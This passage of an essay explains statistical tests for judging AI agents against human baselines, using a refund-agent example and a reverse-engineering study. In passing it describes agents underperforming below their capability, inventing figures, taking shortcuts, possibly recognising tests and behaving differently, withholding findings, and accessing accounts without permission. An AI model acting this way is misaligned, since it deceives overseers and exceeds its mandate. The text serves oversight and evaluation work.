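The other score measures how closely the AI's effects match people's in pattern and size, with 1 as a perfect match. The best model scored only 0.265, while Liu and colleagues estimate that a perfect human replication would score about 0.93. The significance test was correct to reject the models, but only the scores show how much they differed from people.

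Liu and colleagues were looking for models that imitate people, and for that purpose any difference is a defect. A retailer using a refund agent instead needs to know whether a difference breaches the agent's mandate and whether it is large enough to matter.

### Counting only breaches of the mandate

The simplest precaution is to leave speed, style and method out of the comparison. If the retailer counts only refunds outside policy, it will not flag the agent for answering in seconds or for reading the order history with a script.

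This deals with most of the differences Wang and colleagues found. The agents' use of code would no longer count, but the invented amounts still would, provided someone checked them against the bills. A rule-based check could help by requiring the agent to read the source of every number it reports.

The precaution works less well where the mandate is vague. The agent that asks for a photo in 30% of requests breaks no rule, and only the comparison with workers drew attention to this. An AI's stated reasons do not resolve such cases either. Posner notes that language models give plausible legal arguments, but it is unclear whether their decisions are really based on these arguments.

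The retailer can still use such differences to choose files to read, as long as it runs its formal tests only on breaches.

Counting breaches also does not help with the agent that could reach 0.2% but grants 1.5%. All 750 of its refunds outside policy are breaches, but the staff would commit more.

### Setting a margin in advance

In a non-inferiority test, the agent passes only if the data show that any shortfall relative to people is smaller than a fixed margin. This reverses the usual burden of proof. In an ordinary test, the agent passes unless the retailer can show a difference, so a small sample works in the agent's favor.

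Let d be the agent's rate of refunds outside policy minus the workers' rate, and let δ be the margin. The agent passes at the 5% level if

d + 1.645 × SE < δ.

The left side is the upper end of a one-sided 95% confidence interval for the difference. Suppose the retailer sets δ at 1 percentage point, or 500 refunds a month, and the agent and the workers each grant 8 in 400. Then d is 0 and the standard error is 0.99 points, so the upper limit is about 1.6 points. The agent fails even though its record matches the workers', because 400 requests are too few to rule out a difference of 1 point.

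The number of requests needed depends on how far the agent's true rate is from the limit. The table assumes that workers have a 2% rate and the retailer wants 80% power. It ignores correlation within workers, which would raise the number of requests needed.

| Agent's true rate | Distance from the limit of 3% | Requests on each side |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | 1 point | about 2,400 |
| 1.5% | 1.5 points | about 940 |
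| 0.2% | 2.8 points | about 170 |

The last figure is too optimistic, because the workers would grant only 3 or 4 refunds outside policy in 170 requests and the formula is unreliable for such small counts. Still, a much better agent can pass with a fairly small sample, and the retailer has no reason to be suspicious of the agent's improvement.

#### A test against skilled reverse engineers

Doria, De Rosa and colleagues (2026) ran such a test in *Humans vs. Machines*, a study of reverse engineering. Reverse engineers work out what a program does from its compiled form, without the source code. The researchers gave nine models two programs that 48 people had analyzed in an earlier study. Each model made five attempts at each program, using the same analysis software as the people. A write-up could earn up to seven points, one for each thing the analyst had to understand.

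Doria and colleagues compared the models with the ten best people for each program and set the margin at one point. They chose one point because it equals one item on the scoring list, and even strong analysts sometimes miss an item. The table gives the average scores.

| Group or model | First program ("RPC") | Second program ("Secrets") |
|---|---|---|
| Ten best people | 6.7 | 5.5 |
| GPT-5.5 Pro | 6.8 | 6.0 |
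| Claude Opus 4.8 | 6.6 | 6.0 |
| Kimi K3 | 6.6 | 6.2 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 2.2 | 3.2 |

On RPC, Claude Opus 4.8 scored 0.1 points less than the best people. The published averages and standard deviations give a standard error of about 0.27, and with so few attempts the multiplier is 1.86 instead of 1.645. The lower limit of the difference is therefore

−0.1 − 1.86 × 0.27 ≈ −0.6.

This is above −1, so the model passes. After a correction for running 18 tests, GPT-5.5 Pro, Claude Opus 4.8 and Kimi K3 passed on both programs.

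The researchers also tested the three leading commercial models, GPT-5.5 Pro, Claude Opus 4.8 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, as a group. On Secrets, the group was 0.43 points behind the best people, with a lower limit of −0.92, so it just passed. On RPC, it was 1.5 points behind, with a lower limit of −2.21, and failed because of Gemini's low scores. A retailer that uses several models should test each one separately, because an average can hide both a good model and a bad one.

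The three successful models worked quite differently from people. On RPC, the typical strong model made 82% of its moves between parts of the program that were not directly connected, compared with 7% for the best people. It returned to code it had already seen in only 8% of its views, while people did so in 86%. Both groups eventually looked at about the same share of the program. The models finished in about 10 minutes on average and the people in 75. All three models understood the program as well as the experts did, but they would have failed a test that compared their methods with people's.

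The result covers only two small programs and may not hold for others. The programs were public before some of the models finished training, and Doria and colleagues cannot rule out that these models had seen them. GPT-5.1 graded the write-ups, and an audit of 200 of its decisions found that 94.5% were right. At that rate, it would get about 0.4 points wrong per seven-point write-up. That is not negligible next to a margin of one point, although errors in opposite directions would partly cancel out.

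#### When a difference in either direction is bad

An equivalence test checks whether a difference lies within a chosen margin, between −δ and +δ. It consists of two one-sided tests, and at the 5% level the result passes if the whole 90% confidence interval for the difference lies within that margin.

Doria and colleagues used such a test after giving their three best models the original source code instead of a reconstruction. The models then looked at much less of each program. Their average score on RPC changed by 0.27 points, with a 90% interval from 0.006 to 0.53. The interval excludes zero, so there was probably a real change, but it lies well within the one-point margin, so the scores count as equivalent. For practical purposes, equivalence was the more useful finding.

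Equivalence is a suitable standard for behavior that can go wrong in both directions, such as asking for photos, where too few requests let fraud through and too many put customers off. Until the retailer has written a rule for photo requests, it could require the agent's rate to stay within 5 points of the workers' 5%. Equivalence is the wrong standard for refunds outside policy, because an agent that gave them 0.2% of the time would fail for being 1.8 points better than the workers.

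#### Choosing the margin

The retailer has to choose the margin before it sees the results, because otherwise it could always pick one that the agent passes. The margin should depend on how much harm an extra breach causes. A margin of one point may be tolerable for $40 refunds but far too much for payments to the wrong person's account. Variation among workers is a poor basis for the margin, because very uneven habits would then justify a generous one.

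The comparison group also has to stay fixed. If the retailer lets each new version of the agent be half a point worse than the last, four updates could take the rate from 2% to 4% without failing a test. Comparing every version with the same human baseline prevents this.

An agent that grants 1.5% when it could reach 0.2% still passes an ordinary non-inferiority test. The retailer can catch this by requiring the agent to be better than people by a set amount. If the agent's rate must be at least 1 percentage point below the workers' 2%, an agent at 1.5% fails and one at 0.2% passes. If the retailer knows the agent's rate from checking all its decisions, it would need roughly 1,900 human decisions to confirm that the 0.2% agent meets this requirement. The retailer could also set a fixed ceiling, such as 0.5%, which requires no human sample but needs some evidence that the agent can stay below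 it.

### Comparing with the best workers or a panel

A stricter human standard leaves less room for a capable agent to deviate. Choosing different people for the comparison can reverse the result, as in the reverse-engineering study. All 48 participants averaged about 4.2 points on RPC. The group of three commercial models averaged 5.2, one point better than the participant average but 1.5 points worse than the top ten.

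Selecting the best people based on the same work used for the comparison can make them look better than they are. Doria and colleagues ranked participants by their points per minute on each program, then used the scores of those who ranked highest on that same program. Some of the ten selected were probably lucky, so their average may overstate what they would usually achieve. This makes the test harder for the models, though some still passed.

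In the refund example, choosing the best 10 workers by their results in the sample would bring the human rate to zero, just as removing the five lax workers would. The retailer should instead choose the workers from earlier records, in line with the competent-driver standard, and then measure them on new requests.

A panel can do better than any of its members. Suppose that three workers decide each request separately and the majority wins. If each makes a mistake in 2% of requests, for unrelated reasons, the majority is wrong in

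3 × 0.02² × 0.98 + 0.02³ ≈ 0.12%

of them. That is low enough to judge even an agent capable of 0.2%, at three times the labor cost. But if half of the workers' mistakes come from a confusing clause that misleads everyone, the panel's rate is still slightly above 1%.

*Evaluating Large Language Models as Judicial Decision-Makers* (2026) applies a similar idea to criminal sentences, for which nobody knows the correct answer, by using the average sentence given by a group of judges as its benchmark. Every model deviated less from that average than the judges themselves did. Averaging removes much of the difference between strict and lenient judges, so the average is a steadier reference than any one judge. It does not remove a leaning that most of the judges share, such as the sympathy in Posner and Saran's experiment.

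### Tracking the agent against its own best level

Once an agent outperforms even the best workers, its own past record is a stricter standard than theirs. Suppose software checked all the agent's decisions in its first month and found that 100 of them, or 0.2%, were refunds outside policy. If the number later rises to 750, the retailer can see at once that something has changed, even though the staff would have granted 1,000 such refunds.

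Even a sample of 400 would be enough. An agent with a true rate of 0.2% would grant 6 or more refunds outside policy in a sample that size only about 0.02% of the time. Those 6 refunds would not seem unusual compared with the workers' 8.

The best level has to come from plenty of data. If the agent's true rate is 0.5%, there is about an 82% chance that at least one of twelve monthly samples of 400 will contain no refunds outside policy. A retailer that used such a lucky sample as the standard would suspect a problem every time the agent returned to its usual rate. It could avoid this by checking all of one month's decisions or by combining several samples.

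The requests may also have become harder. To find out, the retailer can run the earlier version of the agent on the new requests, in a copy of the system where its decisions have no effect. If the earlier version also breaks policy in 1.5% of cases, the requests probably explain the rise. If its rate is still 0.2%, the retailer should look for a fault in the new version.

This comparison fails if the agent has granted 1.5% since its first day, just as a control chart misses a fault that was already present in its reference period. The retailer then needs other evidence of what the agent can do, such as its results on test requests with known answers, or whether a different model does better on the same work. If the agent makes almost no mistakes on the tests but still breaks policy in 1.5% of real requests, the retailer needs to explain the gap. The gap could be wider if the agent recognized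 the tests. If the agent did badly on the tests too, the retailer would have no reason to look further.

### When no person can do the task

Some work may have no human rate, because the task is too large, too fast or too difficult for anyone. A retailer's agent might, for example, compare each request with millions of others to find organized fraud. The retailer could give people more time or better tools, but at some point they would no longer be doing the same task.

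People can sometimes score work that they could not have produced. In the reverse-engineering study, the ten weakest participants averaged 1.7 of seven points on RPC and 0.7 on Secrets. But the people who built the challenges knew what was in them, so anyone with a list of the correct answers could have checked a write-up. The retailer could likewise plant a few invented fraud rings in a copy of its data and count how many the agent finds. This measures how well the agent finds planted cases, which may be easier than real ones.

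People may also be able to redo parts of the task. Nobody can compare millions of requests, but a worker can judge whether ten that the agent has linked belong together. This gives a human reference for that step, but it would not reveal fraud that the agent chose not to report, since those cases would never reach the worker.

Another option is to use human work on smaller versions of the task as the reference and assume the agent behaves similarly on the full version. That assumption is doubtful because Thaman's agents tended to take more shortcuts as tasks became harder.

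The mandate still applies to actions that people can understand, even if they cannot follow the analysis behind them. The retailer can check whether the agent opened accounts it had no permission to read, moved money without approval or reported a match that isn't in its data. But without workers to compare the agent with, someone has to think of each rule in advance.
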